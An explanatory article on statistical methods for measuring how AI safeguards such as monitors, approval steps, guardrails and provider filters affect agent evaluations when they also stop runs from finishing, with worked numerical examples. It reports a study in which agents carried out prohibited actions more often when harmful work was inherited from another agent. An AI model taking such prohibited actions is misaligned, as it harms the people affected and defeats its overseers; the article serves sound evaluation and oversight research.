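# Causal effect estimation when an intervention also changes whether an agent run completes

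## Agent runs, interventions and outcomes that may not exist

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which it calls repeatedly while working on a task. Developers often add a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads the agent's actions and can stop it, a filter that edits its text, or a review step that holds certain commands until someone approves them. To learn how the safeguard affects the agent's work, an evaluator can run the agent many times with it and many times without it, and compare the results.

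The comparison goes wrong if the safeguard also changes which runs finish, because a stopped run leaves no finished work to grade. Different kinds of runs may then finish with a monitor than without one, so the gap between their scores need not be an effect of the monitor, even if the monitor was assigned at random. Medical statisticians met the same problem with patients who die before a measurement, and economists with people who have no wage because they have no job. Two of the effects they defined in response are the survivor average causal effect, which covers only units that would finish either way, and the conditional separable effect, which treats the intervention as two parts, one acting on completion and one on the outcome.

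### How a run ends

An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the prompt until the agent stops. Ideally, the run ends with a final output, such as a software patch or a report.

A monitor or a human reviewer can end the run earlier. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a person or a program reviews each tool call an agent proposes. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five possible decisions: approve the call, modify its arguments, reject it with an explanation to the model, escalate it to another reviewer, or terminate the run. The same reviewer can therefore change what an agent produces in some runs and prevent it from producing anything in others. A reviewer that never chooses to terminate can still end a run if the agent executes its own tool calls outside Inspect, because such a run stops automatically after three rejected responses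 in a row.

Refusals are another ending. The model may decline the task, or the company that serves the model may block the request.

A safeguard can also end a run indirectly by causing it to reach a limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on clock time, working time, messages, model turns, tokens and money. Inspect counts the time a tool call waits for approval toward clock time but not working time, so a slow reviewer can cause timeouts under a clock-time limit but not under a working-time limit.

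Finally, a run can end early because the infrastructure fails. When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traced much of this to strict memory limits, which killed a container (the isolated environment an agent works in) the moment it exceeded its allocation. The error rate fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits. Better infrastructure changes how often runs end for each reason, but some still end early. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later gave every task the same eight-hour timeout, and the errors that remain are largely refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit.

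### Completion, outcomes and potential outcomes

Let A = 1 when the intervention is on and A = 0 when it is off. Let S = 1 if the run completes, meaning it reaches a final output that can be scored, and S = 0 if it does not. Let Y be the outcome, the score of that output.

A causal effect compares what would happen to the same unit under two settings. Each unit has two potential outcomes for completion: S(1) is its completion status if the intervention is on, and S(0) its status if the intervention is off. Y(1) and Y(0) are the corresponding scores. An experiment reveals only one member of each pair, since a run takes place under one setting:

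S = A·S(1) + (1 − A)·S(0).

The average effect of the intervention on completion is E[S(1) − S(0)], where E means the average over all units. Randomization makes it possible to estimate this average without ever seeing both potential outcomes of one unit. If chance alone decides A, then the units in each arm are, on average, alike in S(1) and S(0), and

E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 0] = E[S(1) − S(0)].

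The argument also requires that one run's result not depend on the setting other runs received. Agent experiments can violate this condition if both arms share a quota of model requests, because heavy traffic in one arm can make runs in the other time out. Anthropic has also observed, though only anecdotally, that pass rates drift with the time of day, so an evaluator should shuffle runs from the two arms together instead of running one arm after the other.

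The definition of "the same unit" is less obvious for agents than for patients, because two runs of one agent on one task can differ by chance alone. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills for agents, lists a task, a task with a random seed, and a pair of runs as possible units. The choice makes little difference to the average effect on completion, but it matters a good deal for any effect that refers to S(1) and S(0) jointly.

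An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate, and analysts define it before they choose a method. Drug regulators made the term standard. Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of an international guideline, trial sponsors should define the estimand first and then design the trial around it. The definition must cover intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect how the measurements are interpreted or whether they exist. Zhang applies this scheme to agents. An estimand for agents specifies a population of tasks, the settings being compared, the outcome, a summary such as a difference in means, and a way of handling intercurrent events, which in Zhang's account include infrastructure failures and exhausted budgets.

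### Failed, missing and undefined outcomes

A run can lack a passing score for different reasons. If the agent finished its code and the code failed the tests, the outcome is a failure, and Y = 0. If the agent finished but the test server crashed, the outcome is missing. The code would either pass or fail the tests, so Y has a value, but nobody recorded it. If a monitor stopped the agent halfway, the outcome is undefined because there is no finished code to test.

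Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021), in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding*, use "censoring" for an outcome that exists but is not recorded and "truncation" for one that does not exist. They write Y(a) = * whenever S(a) = 0 to show that the outcome is undefined, rather than zero or unknown.

An evaluator can often recover a missing score by rerunning the tests, or estimate it from similar runs. Rerunning the tests cannot recover an undefined score, so the evaluator has to ask a different question, or ask the same question about a smaller group of units. One study can need both remedies. For example, *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes* (2025) treats truncation by death and ordinary missing data as separate problems within one trial.

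The term "truncation by death" comes from medicine. The statistician Donald Rubin first encountered the problem in the early 1990s while consulting for the drug company Amgen on a treatment for ALS, a disease that destroys the motor neurons and usually kills by respiratory failure. The trial's main outcome was quality of life two years after randomization, measured by how much air a patient could blow out. Many patients died before then, and the project team had been trying to treat their absent measurements as missing data. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that this is the wrong framework because a patient who has died has no quality of life to fill in. He also rejects entering a zero, because that assumes a particular trade-off between poor quality of life and death, which could differ from person to person and which the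 trial did not measure.

The same structure also occurs in cases that don't involve death. Rubin's other examples include final test scores for students who drop out of school and the effect of job training on wages. The second example applies to wages but not to income, because a person without a job has no wage but may have an income of zero.

### The outcome decides the case

Whether a halted run has a defined outcome depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. If a monitor stops a run after ten minutes, the evaluator can still determine whether harm occurred, because the log records what the agent did in those ten minutes. But the quality of the finished code is undefined, because there is no finished code. The table sorts the common endings by two outcomes that an evaluator might choose.

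| How the run ended | Did the agent take a prohibited action before the end? | Does the finished code pass the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, tests ran | Recorded | Recorded, as a pass or a failure |
| Final output, test server crashed | Recorded | Missing |
| Monitor halted the run | Recorded | Undefined |
| Refusal | Recorded | Undefined |
| Time, message or cost cap | Recorded | Undefined |
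| Machine crashed, log lost | Missing | Undefined, or missing if the question concerns runs on working machines |

Zhao and Lin (2026) faced this choice in *DEPUTYBENCH*, which pairs suspicious office requests that an agent should decline with legitimate twins that it should complete. When a model provider blocked a request, they counted the block as a safe stop on the suspicious side, unless harm had already occurred, and as a failure to complete on the legitimate side. Both readings are reasonable because the outcomes are whether an action took place and whether the task got done, and both are defined for a blocked run. They also set aside 174 legitimate runs in which the agent asked for verification and the benchmark had no scripted reply. Counting those runs as failures lowers the paired success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points for some models.

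When a coding run is halted, whatever files the agent had written can still be tested. Inspect does this by default for runs that hit a cap: it scores the state they had reached, "nearly always" as incorrect according to UK AISI. This gives every capped run a well-defined score, but the score depends on both the quality of the agent's work and when the run was interrupted. An evaluator may want to measure that, though it differs from the quality of finished code.

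Software settings often determine which runs are scored before the evaluator has considered the question. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one in which the scoring code raised an error, and one in which a grader model returned no readable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the first two. If the error had instead occurred while the agent was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score such runs on their partial state, the accuracy could have been 1/3. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that a run with a refusal normally stays in the sample and is scored on whatever the agent produced, but one option turns refusals into errors, which by default receive no score. These defaults are sensible for measuring what a model can do. They become a problem when an intervention changes how often agents refuse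 or runs stop, because the settings then partly determine the size of the apparent effect.

Infrastructure failures are the hardest to classify. A crash halfway through a run leaves no finished code, so taken literally, the outcome is undefined. But most evaluators care about how agents perform on working machines, and for that question the outcome is only missing, since repeating the run could supply it. Records don't always show why a run failed. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, 49 of 105 extra attempts had an explicit infrastructure reason, 11 failed validation checks, and 45 had neither an exit status nor a reason. The study leaves the cause of those 45 unresolved. It does score error exits of the surrounding software as outcomes, which makes sense because that software is what it tests.

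Crashes also don't happen at random. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict memory limits would have failed anyway, although a brief memory spike could also end a run that was going to succeed. Dropping crashed runs can therefore overstate an agent's performance. Retrying them can also distort the results. UK AISI warns that if only certain inputs trigger an error, those inputs get extra attempts and so a better chance of success.

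Medicine also has not fully settled the boundary between missing outcomes and outcomes that do not exist. The FDA's guideline states plainly that "Measurements after a subject dies do not exist" and classes a patient's withdrawal from a study as a missing data problem. But EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of questions about the guideline, still asks what "existence of the measurements" means for events that occur after a treatment is assigned but before it starts.

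### How far these methods have reached agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated a survivor average causal effect or a conditional separable effect on agent runs. Zhang's review comes closest. It recommends using principal stratification, which groups units by their joint potential outcomes, to define the effect of a skill among runs that would trigger its retrieval, but it does not estimate that effect. One study in the review dropped every pair of runs in which either arm had an infrastructure failure, leaving 111 of 113 cases. Excluding so few cases could hardly change the result much, but excluding incomplete runs could matter much more if a monitor halted a third of all runs.

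Other methods borrowed from medical statistics address a different question. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival curves and hazard models to agents, but its outcome is the time at which the agent ends the episode, so no outcome is undefined. Some machine learning research does address truncation by death. For example, *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) applies its method to electronic health records.

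### A monitor on a coding agent

The following example uses invented numbers. An evaluator tests a monitor that reads each command of a coding agent and can halt the run. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the evaluator knows which are which before the runs begin. The evaluator randomly assigns 1,000 runs to each arm, 500 on easy tasks and 500 on hard ones. The outcome Y is 1 if the finished code passes a set of tests hidden from the agent, and 0 if it does not.

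| Arm | Tasks | Runs | Finished (S = 1) | Passed (Y = 1) | Failed (Y = 0) | No finished code (Y = *) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off (A = 0) | Easy | 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| Monitor off (A = 0) | Hard | 500 | 400 | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| Monitor off (A = 0) | All | 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Monitor on (A = 1) | Easy | 500 | 450 | 380 | 70 | 50 |
| Monitor on (A = 1) | Hard | 500 | 150 | 70 | 80 | 350 |
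| Monitor on (A = 1) | All | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 150 | 400 |

A halt, a cap or a refusal ended every unscored run before there was any finished code to score, including the 100 hard runs that stopped early with the monitor off. Scores for these runs don't exist, so they aren't missing data.

The effect on completion can be estimated directly from the counts, because S has a value for every run. The monitor lowers the completion rate from 90% to 60%, an estimated average effect of −0.30. The drop is 10 percentage points on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones. The effect on the hidden tests can't be calculated this way, because Y(1) − Y(0) is defined only for units that would finish under both settings. Which of the 900 runs that finished without the monitor would also have finished with it cannot be determined from the counts.

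## Why comparing only completed runs misleads

The simplest way to deal with runs that have no score is to drop them and compare the pass rates of the runs that finished. In the coding example, 600 of the 900 finished runs passed the hidden tests without the monitor, a rate of 66.7%. With the monitor, 450 of 600 passed, or 75%. The completed-run comparison is the difference between these two rates:

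E[Y | A = 1, S = 1] − E[Y | A = 0, S = 1] = 75% − 66.7% = +8.3 percentage points.

An evaluator who stopped here would report that the monitor improves the agent's code. In this example the monitor actually makes it slightly worse.

### The hidden groups in the example

Because the numbers are invented, we can list how each task would have ended both with and without the monitor, which we couldn't observe in a real experiment. Suppose for now that each task has one fixed result under each setting. Real agents are less predictable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 80.7% of runs completed, and many agent configurations finished a task on some runs but ran out of budget on others.

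Each arm then contains the same mix of 1,000 tasks:

| When does the run finish? | Easy | Hard | All | Passes without the monitor | Passes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the monitor | 450 | 150 | 600 | 480 (405 easy, 75 hard) | 450 (380 easy, 70 hard) |
| Only without the monitor | 50 | 250 | 300 | 120 (45 easy, 75 hard) | No finished code |
| Never | 0 | 100 | 100 | No finished code | No finished code |

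The 600 tasks in the top row are the only ones with a score under both settings. Their pass rate is 80% without the monitor and 75% with it, so the monitor lowers it by 5 points, even though the comparison of completed runs showed an increase.

The error comes from the 300 tasks that finish only without the monitor. They are mostly hard, and the agent passes just 40% of them. In the arm without the monitor they pull the average down from 80% to 66.7%. In the other arm the monitor halts them, so they pull nothing down. The apparent gain is the sum of a real loss and a difference in which runs finished:

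+8.3 = −5 + (1/3) × (80 − 40).

Here 1/3 is the share of finished runs in the unmonitored arm that the monitor would have halted, and 80 − 40 is the difference in pass rates between the runs it would let finish and the runs it would halt. A monitor that halted the same 300 runs without changing the agent's code would still raise the pass rate among finished runs by 13.3 points.

Comparing only completed runs can also make a helpful intervention look harmful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment that keeps more weak patients alive than the control does. The treated survivors are then frailer on average, so a good treatment can look harmful. The same could happen with a tool that helps agents complete runs that looked hopeless, because those runs are likely to be hard ones.

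### Conditioning on completion undoes randomization

Half of the runs in each arm were on easy tasks, but among finished runs the share was 56% without the monitor (500 of 900) and 75% with it (450 of 600). Finished runs therefore lack the balance that randomization created, whatever their test results.

In the notation of potential outcomes, randomization guarantees that

E[Y | A = a, S = 1] = E[Y(a) | S(a) = 1].

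The completed-run comparison therefore compares the average of Y(1) among units with S(1) = 1 to the average of Y(0) among units with S(0) = 1. These are different groups whenever the intervention changes which units finish. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, conclude that such a contrast "need not be a causal effect in either" population. They also distinguish it from a local effect, which applies to a definite subgroup. The completed-run comparison has no causal target until someone refines the question.

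A causal graph shows where the imbalance comes from. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the coding example, one arrow runs from the monitor (A) to completion (S), because the monitor halts runs. Another runs from A to the test result (Y), because the monitor can change the code in runs that finish. A third runs from S to Y, because an unfinished run has no result. Piccininni and Stensrud draw this graph for medical trials in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026), with an added node, U, for unmeasured causes of both completion and the outcome. For a coding agent, U might be how well the agent has understood the task. A confused agent issues odd commands, which get it halted, and it also writes worse code.

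A is randomized, so no arrow points into it, and the monitor and the agent's confusion are unrelated across all 2,000 runs. But A and U both have arrows into S, which makes S a "collider". When the evaluator looks only at runs with S = 1, A and U become related. A confused agent seldom finishes when monitored, so a finished run from a confused agent probably came from the arm without the monitor. The monitor's finished runs then pass more often even if the monitor has no effect on any agent's code. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* describes the same structure in a trial where aggressive treatment reduces kidney failure and the researchers want to know about heart attacks among patients whose kidneys failed.

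Sorting tasks by difficulty removes only part of the problem. On easy tasks, the pass rate falls from 90% to 84.4%. This is the correct effect for the 450 easy tasks that finish either way, because the 50 that the monitor halts would also have passed 90% of the time without it. On hard tasks, completed runs still show a gain, from 37.5% (150 of 400) to 46.7% (70 of 150), even though the pass rate for the 150 that finish either way falls from 50% to 46.7%. Among hard tasks, something the evaluator has not measured affects both halting and passing.

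The remaining runs would still be comparable if the monitor halted runs for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the code, such as by halting a random third of all runs that would otherwise finish. Piccininni and Stensrud work out when this gives a comparison among survivors a causal meaning. The coding example does not meet this condition, because the monitor lets 90% of the easy runs that would otherwise finish do so, but only 37.5% of the hard ones.

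Researchers often make this kind of comparison, sometimes without noticing. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) describes it as a common mistake in political science, where experimenters drop participants or control for variables that the treatment may have affected. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials a question about voting, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which they could measure only for the emails that officials answered. If the officials who would answer only when the name was white tended to write curt replies, they would lower the average friendliness toward white names and make discrimination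 look smaller than it was.

Agent evaluations also filter runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, excludes infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of all trials, before analyzing how agents fail. This is sensible for that analysis because a crashed container reveals little about a model. The filter keeps timeouts, which the benchmark grades on whatever state the agent left, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. In a comparison of two arms, though, such a filter can bias the result unless it removes the same kinds of runs from both.

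### Equal completion rates are not enough

Checking whether the two arms finished equally often is not in general a valid test for bias, as Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2026) found in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*. Economists use this check more than any other when people drop out of field experiments, and 79% of the 96 experiments in the paper's review reported it.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Some units finish under both settings, some only with the intervention, some only without it, and some never. Write p(both), p(only on) and p(only off) for the shares of the groups that finish at least sometimes. Then

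completion rate with the intervention = p(both) + p(only on),

completion rate without it = p(both) + p(only off).

The rates are equal whenever p(only on) = p(only off), however large those two groups are.

A different monitor might halt some runs but also reject pointless commands that would have used up the agent's budget. Out of 1,000 tasks, 600 finish either way and pass 80% of the time under both settings. Another 200 finish only without the monitor and pass 40% of the time, and the remaining 200 finish only with it and pass 80%. Both arms have a completion rate of 80%, but the pass rate among finished runs is 70% without the monitor (560 of 800) and 80% with it (640 of 800). The evaluator would see a 10-point gain and identical completion rates, although the monitor had no effect on any task that finishes either way.

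Ghanem and colleagues repeat an example of this pattern from education. A remedial mathematics program in public schools might keep struggling students from dropping out, while larger classes might lead parents of strong students to move them to private schools. The same number of students could be left to test with and without the program, even though the students differ.

Equal completion rates mean that the same units finished in both arms if the intervention can only prevent completion and never cause it. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, p(only on) is zero, so equal rates imply that p(only off) is zero too. Monotonicity is plausible for a monitor that can only halt runs, but much less plausible for one that also gives the agent feedback. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) also warns against relying on equal rates when monotonicity fails.

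Unequal completion rates do not prove bias either, since the groups that finish under different settings may have the same distribution of outcomes. Ghanem and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the arms on outcomes measured before the experiment, separately for people who stayed and people who left. An agent evaluator could do something similar with each task's pass rate in earlier runs without the monitor. A difference between arms would be a warning sign of bias, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because past pass rates may not capture whatever the monitor reacts to.

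In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a guardrail product made by their own company, Responsible AI Labs, on 400 tool-call scenarios with four models. They compared four conditions, with 1,600 runs each: no guardrail, a check on the agent's text, a check on each proposed tool call, and a tool-call check that also let the agent revise its plan. Unsafe tool use fell from 10.6% in the first condition to 7.1% in the last. Task completion was nearly constant, at 70.2%, 71.0%, 70.8% and 71.3% in the four conditions. However, a chart caption in the paper gives completion as 34–38%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

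In both sets of figures, the guardrails had little effect on the overall completion rate, whereas the monitor in the coding example cut it by 30 points. A large selection problem is therefore less likely, but different scenarios may still have been completed with and without the guardrails. The guardrails had false positive rates of about 2%, which could have stopped some runs from finishing, and revised plans could have rescued others. Such differences would affect a comparison of the quality of completed work, but not the result on unsafe tool use, because that outcome is defined for unfinished runs too.

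### A tie among completed pairs

A small agent experiment shows how much a summary can miss when it covers only completed runs. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (Guangzhe Zhang, 2026) reanalyzes a test of ReVerPi, an extension that shortens an agent's working history by replacing large, older tool outputs with short excerpts. The agent can look up the originals in an archive. Shorter histories make each model request cheaper, but the agent may need more requests to find the information it is looking for.

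The agents answered questions about the source code of Python packages. The software froze a run at the first tool output that ReVerPi could shorten, a point Zhang calls the intervention boundary. It then scheduled two continuations from the same saved state, one with the full history and one with the shortened history. Each could make up to twelve further model requests. The continuations ran one after the other, and if the first used up its twelve requests without answering, the software never started the second. A wrong answer did not prevent the second from starting, because it still counted as finishing.

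Of 76 planned pairs, 44 finished before there was anything to shorten, 5 stopped early for other reasons, and 27 reached the boundary. Both continuations gave an answer in 15 of those 27. Both answers were correct in 11 pairs and wrong in 2. In the other 2 pairs, only one answer was correct, once with the full history and once with the shortened one. Continuations with the full history and those with the shortened history therefore each gave 12 correct answers out of 15.

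This tie has a different flaw from the completed-run comparison in the coding example. Both sides cover the same 15 starting points, so the tie correctly describes those pairs. It is misleading only as a summary of how shortening affects success in general, because it leaves out every pair in which a continuation ran out of requests, a failure that shortening could cause.

Zhang therefore defines success as a correct answer within twelve requests. Under this definition a run that hits the cap is a known failure. A continuation that never started has a missing outcome, since running it would have produced either a success or a failure. To find the worst-case bounds, Zhang fills in every missing outcome in the way least favorable to shortening, and then in the way most favorable to it:

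| Pairs | What happened | Successes, full history | Successes, shortened history | Shortened minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Both answered | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | Full was correct, then shortened hit the cap | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | Shortened hit the cap first, full never ran | 0 to 7 | 0 | −7 to 0 |
| 3 | Full hit the cap first, shortened never ran | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to +3 |
| 27 | All boundaries | 14 to 21 | 12 to 15 | −9 to +1 |

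The lower bound is 0 − 2 − 7 + 0 = −9, and the upper bound is 0 − 2 + 0 + 3 = +1, so shortening could have reduced the number of successes by up to nine or increased it by at most one. Over the 27 boundaries, the difference in success rates lies between −33.3 and +3.7 percentage points.

The same calculation works for any paired outcome that is either 0 or 1. Each outcome has a lowest possible value ℓ and a highest possible value u. A known success has ℓ = u = 1, a known failure has ℓ = u = 0, and a missing outcome has ℓ = 0 and u = 1. If P is the outcome with the shortened history and F is the outcome with the full one, the total difference lies between the sum of ℓ(P) − u(F) and the sum of u(P) − ℓ(F) over all pairs. Zhang credits the method to the economist Charles Manski. The range is so wide because the method assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. It describes 27 recorded pairs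 with one run per continuation. It is not a confidence interval, and new runs could turn out differently.

Filling in zeros and ones works when outcomes exist but are missing, not when they are undefined. In the coding example, bounding the effect on tasks that finish with or without the intervention requires trimming the finished runs instead.

Reweighting the completed pairs cannot correct for the missing runs in the ReVerPi data. Weighting methods use observed cases to represent similar missing ones, but once a first continuation hit the cap, its companion had no chance of being observed. Comparing only the continuations that ran first avoids the missing companions. Of the 15 full-history runs that went first, 9 were correct and 3 hit the cap, while of the 12 shortened runs that went first, 5 were correct and 7 hit the cap. This fits the suspicion that shortening makes agents run out of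 requests, but a fixed rule rather than chance decided the order, and the two sets contain different tasks.

Pairing can narrow the bounds considerably. Zhang also evaluated a rule that shortens only long histories, which applied to 8 of the 27 boundaries. At the other 19, the rule uses the full history, so its difference from always using the full history is zero, even where the full continuation never ran. The rule gained one success, lost one, and had three unknown differences between −1 and 0, so the net change is between −3 and 0. Calculating a range of successes for each policy separately and subtracting would have given −7 to +4, because the same unobserved run could then count as a success for one policy and a failure for the other.

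Comparing only successful runs also affects estimates of token and request use. In the 11 pairs where both runs answered correctly, shortening the history reduced total token use by 25%. But one task accounted for more than the entire reduction, the median pair used 29% more tokens, and the number of requests rose from 35 to 55. These figures exclude the runs that hit the cap. In one excluded pair, the run with the full history answered correctly after 3 requests and about 84,000 tokens, while the run with the shortened history used 12 requests and about 238,000 tokens without answering.

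Zhang's main recommendation is to commit to running both continuations before seeing the result of either. That would have required at most 120 more model requests here, twelve for each of the ten missing continuations.

### When a provider's filter removes runs

Sometimes the evaluator does not control which runs are missing. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 20 harmful tasks both as direct requests and as unfinished work inherited from another agent, and measured whether the agent carried out a prohibited action. For one model, accessed through a third party, the provider's filter blocked the direct request in one scenario and the inherited work in another. That left 18 of the 20 pairs complete.

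The missing pairs change the estimand. Wu and colleagues set out to measure the average difference over 20 scenarios, but for this model they could measure it over only 18. Among those, the agent took the prohibited action in five more scenarios when it inherited the work, a difference of 27.8 percentage points. Using all available runs gives 10 of 19 against 4 of 19, or 31.6 points, but the two groups of 19 contain slightly different scenarios. Wu and colleagues treat the paired figure as primary and do not count blocked runs as safe. They also warn that the provider's filtering may be informative, meaning that the agent might have behaved differently in the blocked scenarios than in the others.

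If the question is what the agent would have done without the filter, the reported counts are enough to calculate worst-case bounds for all 20 scenarios. The total counts differ by 10 − 4 = 6, but the complete pairs account for only 5 of that difference. The remaining 1 must come from the two incomplete pairs, so the agent took the prohibited action in the scenario where only the inherited work got through and did not take it in the scenario where only the direct request got through. Each of these pairs contributes a difference of 0 or 1, depending on its missing outcome. The total difference is therefore between 5 and 7 out of 20, or between 25 and 35 percentage points. This ten-point range results from just two blocked runs out of 40 and does not include uncertainty due to chance.

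## Effects that count every run

The biases described so far arise when an evaluator drops runs after the experiment has begun. Keeping every run in the analysis keeps the two arms comparable, and the effect on all runs is the one that matters for many decisions. For example, a developer who turns on a monitor will use it for every task, including the ones it halts.

The total effect is the average difference in the outcome between the two settings across all units. It includes every way the monitor changes the outcome, including by halting runs. McGrath, Kawahara and colleagues (2025) state in *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies* that this is the only kind of effect an ideal randomized trial can identify without further assumptions. But a total effect exists only if the outcome has a value for every unit. There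 is no total effect on the quality of finished code, because runs that don't finish have no value for it. To get a total effect, the evaluator has to change the outcome or the settings being compared.

Drug regulators have a standard list of ways to do this. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common technical rules for drug trials. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), the guideline behind the FDA's edition, describes five strategies for handling events such as death or stopping treatment. The table applies these strategies to cases where a monitor halts a run.

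| ICH strategy | Treatment of a halted run | Question about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use its outcome regardless of the halt | How does the monitor change an outcome that every run has? |
| Composite variable | Make the halt part of the outcome | How often does the agent deliver working code? |
| Hypothetical | Use the outcome the run would have had without the halt | How would the monitor change the code if it halted nothing? |
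| While on treatment | Use what happened before the halt | How well does the agent work for as long as it runs? |
| Principal stratum | Keep only units that would finish under both settings | How does the monitor change the code on those tasks? |

Only the principal stratum strategy restricts the analysis to a subgroup of units, and it leads to the survivor average causal effect (SACE). Its critics object that nobody can tell who belongs to the subgroup. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, consider such effects not directly relevant to someone deciding whether to use a treatment, and prefer populations that can be identified when the decision is made. A developer has the same problem, because no setting turns the monitor on only for tasks that would finish with or without it.

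A single study can combine strategies. For example, an evaluator might count halts and refusals as failures but estimate how the agent would have performed if no machine had crashed.

### The effect on completion

In the coding example, the total effect on completion is −30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −34 to −26.

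The effect on completion measures how much work the monitor interrupts, but it doesn't measure anything about the code. It also doesn't distinguish between interruptions. The agent passes 120 of the 300 tasks that finish only without the monitor, but the effect on completion would be the same if it passed all 300 or none.

Whether a run completes also doesn't show how long it lasted. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Ortholand, Lee and Bind, 2026), a review of estimands for ALS trials, recommends reporting the SACE together with the effect on restricted mean survival time, the average time patients live up to a fixed date. With a one-hour limit, a coding run halted after ten minutes would count as 10 minutes and one halted after fifty as 50. A completed run should count as the full 60, however early the agent finished, since an agent, unlike a patient, can stop because it has succeeded.

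### Counting an unfinished run as a failure

A composite outcome combines completion and quality in one score. The simplest version is 1 if the run delivers code that passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, so an unfinished run counts as a failure. The monitor's effect is then

450/1,000 − 600/1,000 = 45% − 60% = −15 percentage points,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. This is probably what a developer who simply needs working code wants to know.

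Its weakness is that it mixes two effects. In the example's hidden groups, passes fall from 480 to 450 on the 600 tasks that finish with or without the monitor, which accounts for 3 of the 15 points. The other 12 come from the 120 tasks that the agent would have passed if the monitor had let it finish. The observed counts can't separate these parts, so a developer who learns only that the effect is −15 points doesn't know whether to fix the monitor's halting rule or its influence on the code.

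The answer also depends on the score given to an unfinished run. Let a failed run score 0, a passing run 1, and an unfinished run c. The effect becomes

(0.45 + 0.40c) − (0.60 + 0.10c) = −0.15 + 0.30c.

| Score of an unfinished run (c) | Average, monitor off | Average, monitor on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than failing code) | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0 (as bad as failing code) | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
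| 0.5 (halfway to passing code) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 (as good as passing code) | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |

The choice of c is a judgment about what an unfinished run is worth, so more data won't determine it. For this reason, Rubin objected to scoring death as zero. The judgment is often easier to make for agent runs. If failing code takes an engineer two hours to debug and a halted run does no harm, c should be above 0. If a halted run leaves a half-edited repository that someone has to repair, c may be below 0.

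Some methods need only a ranking of outcomes, which they use to compare a random run from each arm. If passing code ranks above failing code, and failing code above no code, the monitored run wins 19.5% of comparisons, loses 45% and ties in the rest. If producing no code instead ranks above producing failing code, the monitored run wins 30% and loses 34.5%. It still loses more often than it wins, but the gap shrinks from 25.5 percentage points to 4.5.

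Ortholand and colleagues prefer to compare each unit with itself, which can give a different answer from comparing all pairs of units. Suppose three tasks score 1, 2 and 3 without a monitor. With the monitor, the first two score 2 and 3, and the third is halted, which ranks below any score. Two of the three tasks do better with the monitor. But if every monitored result is compared with every unmonitored one, the monitored result is better in three of the nine pairs, worse in four and tied in two. Comparing each task with itself also requires both of its potential outcomes, and no experiment provides both.

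For a graded outcome, such as a rating of the code from 0 to 100, an evaluator can give unfinished runs the lowest rank and compare medians. The exact score given to unfinished runs doesn't matter as long as fewer than half the runs in each arm are unfinished. But the median still depends on how many runs finish. With 40% of monitored runs unfinished, only about a sixth of the finished runs in that arm fall below its median, compared with about 44% in the other arm. McGrath and colleagues warn that such a comparison, although easy to identify, may not match what the investigator wants to learn.

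A halt should count as a success if the task itself is harmful, as with Zhao and Lin's suspicious office requests. But counting every halt by the monitor as a success would be a mistake, because a monitor that halted runs at random would also get credit. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, also advise against building a composite outcome on an event that can occur in only one arm, because the arms then have different definitions of success.

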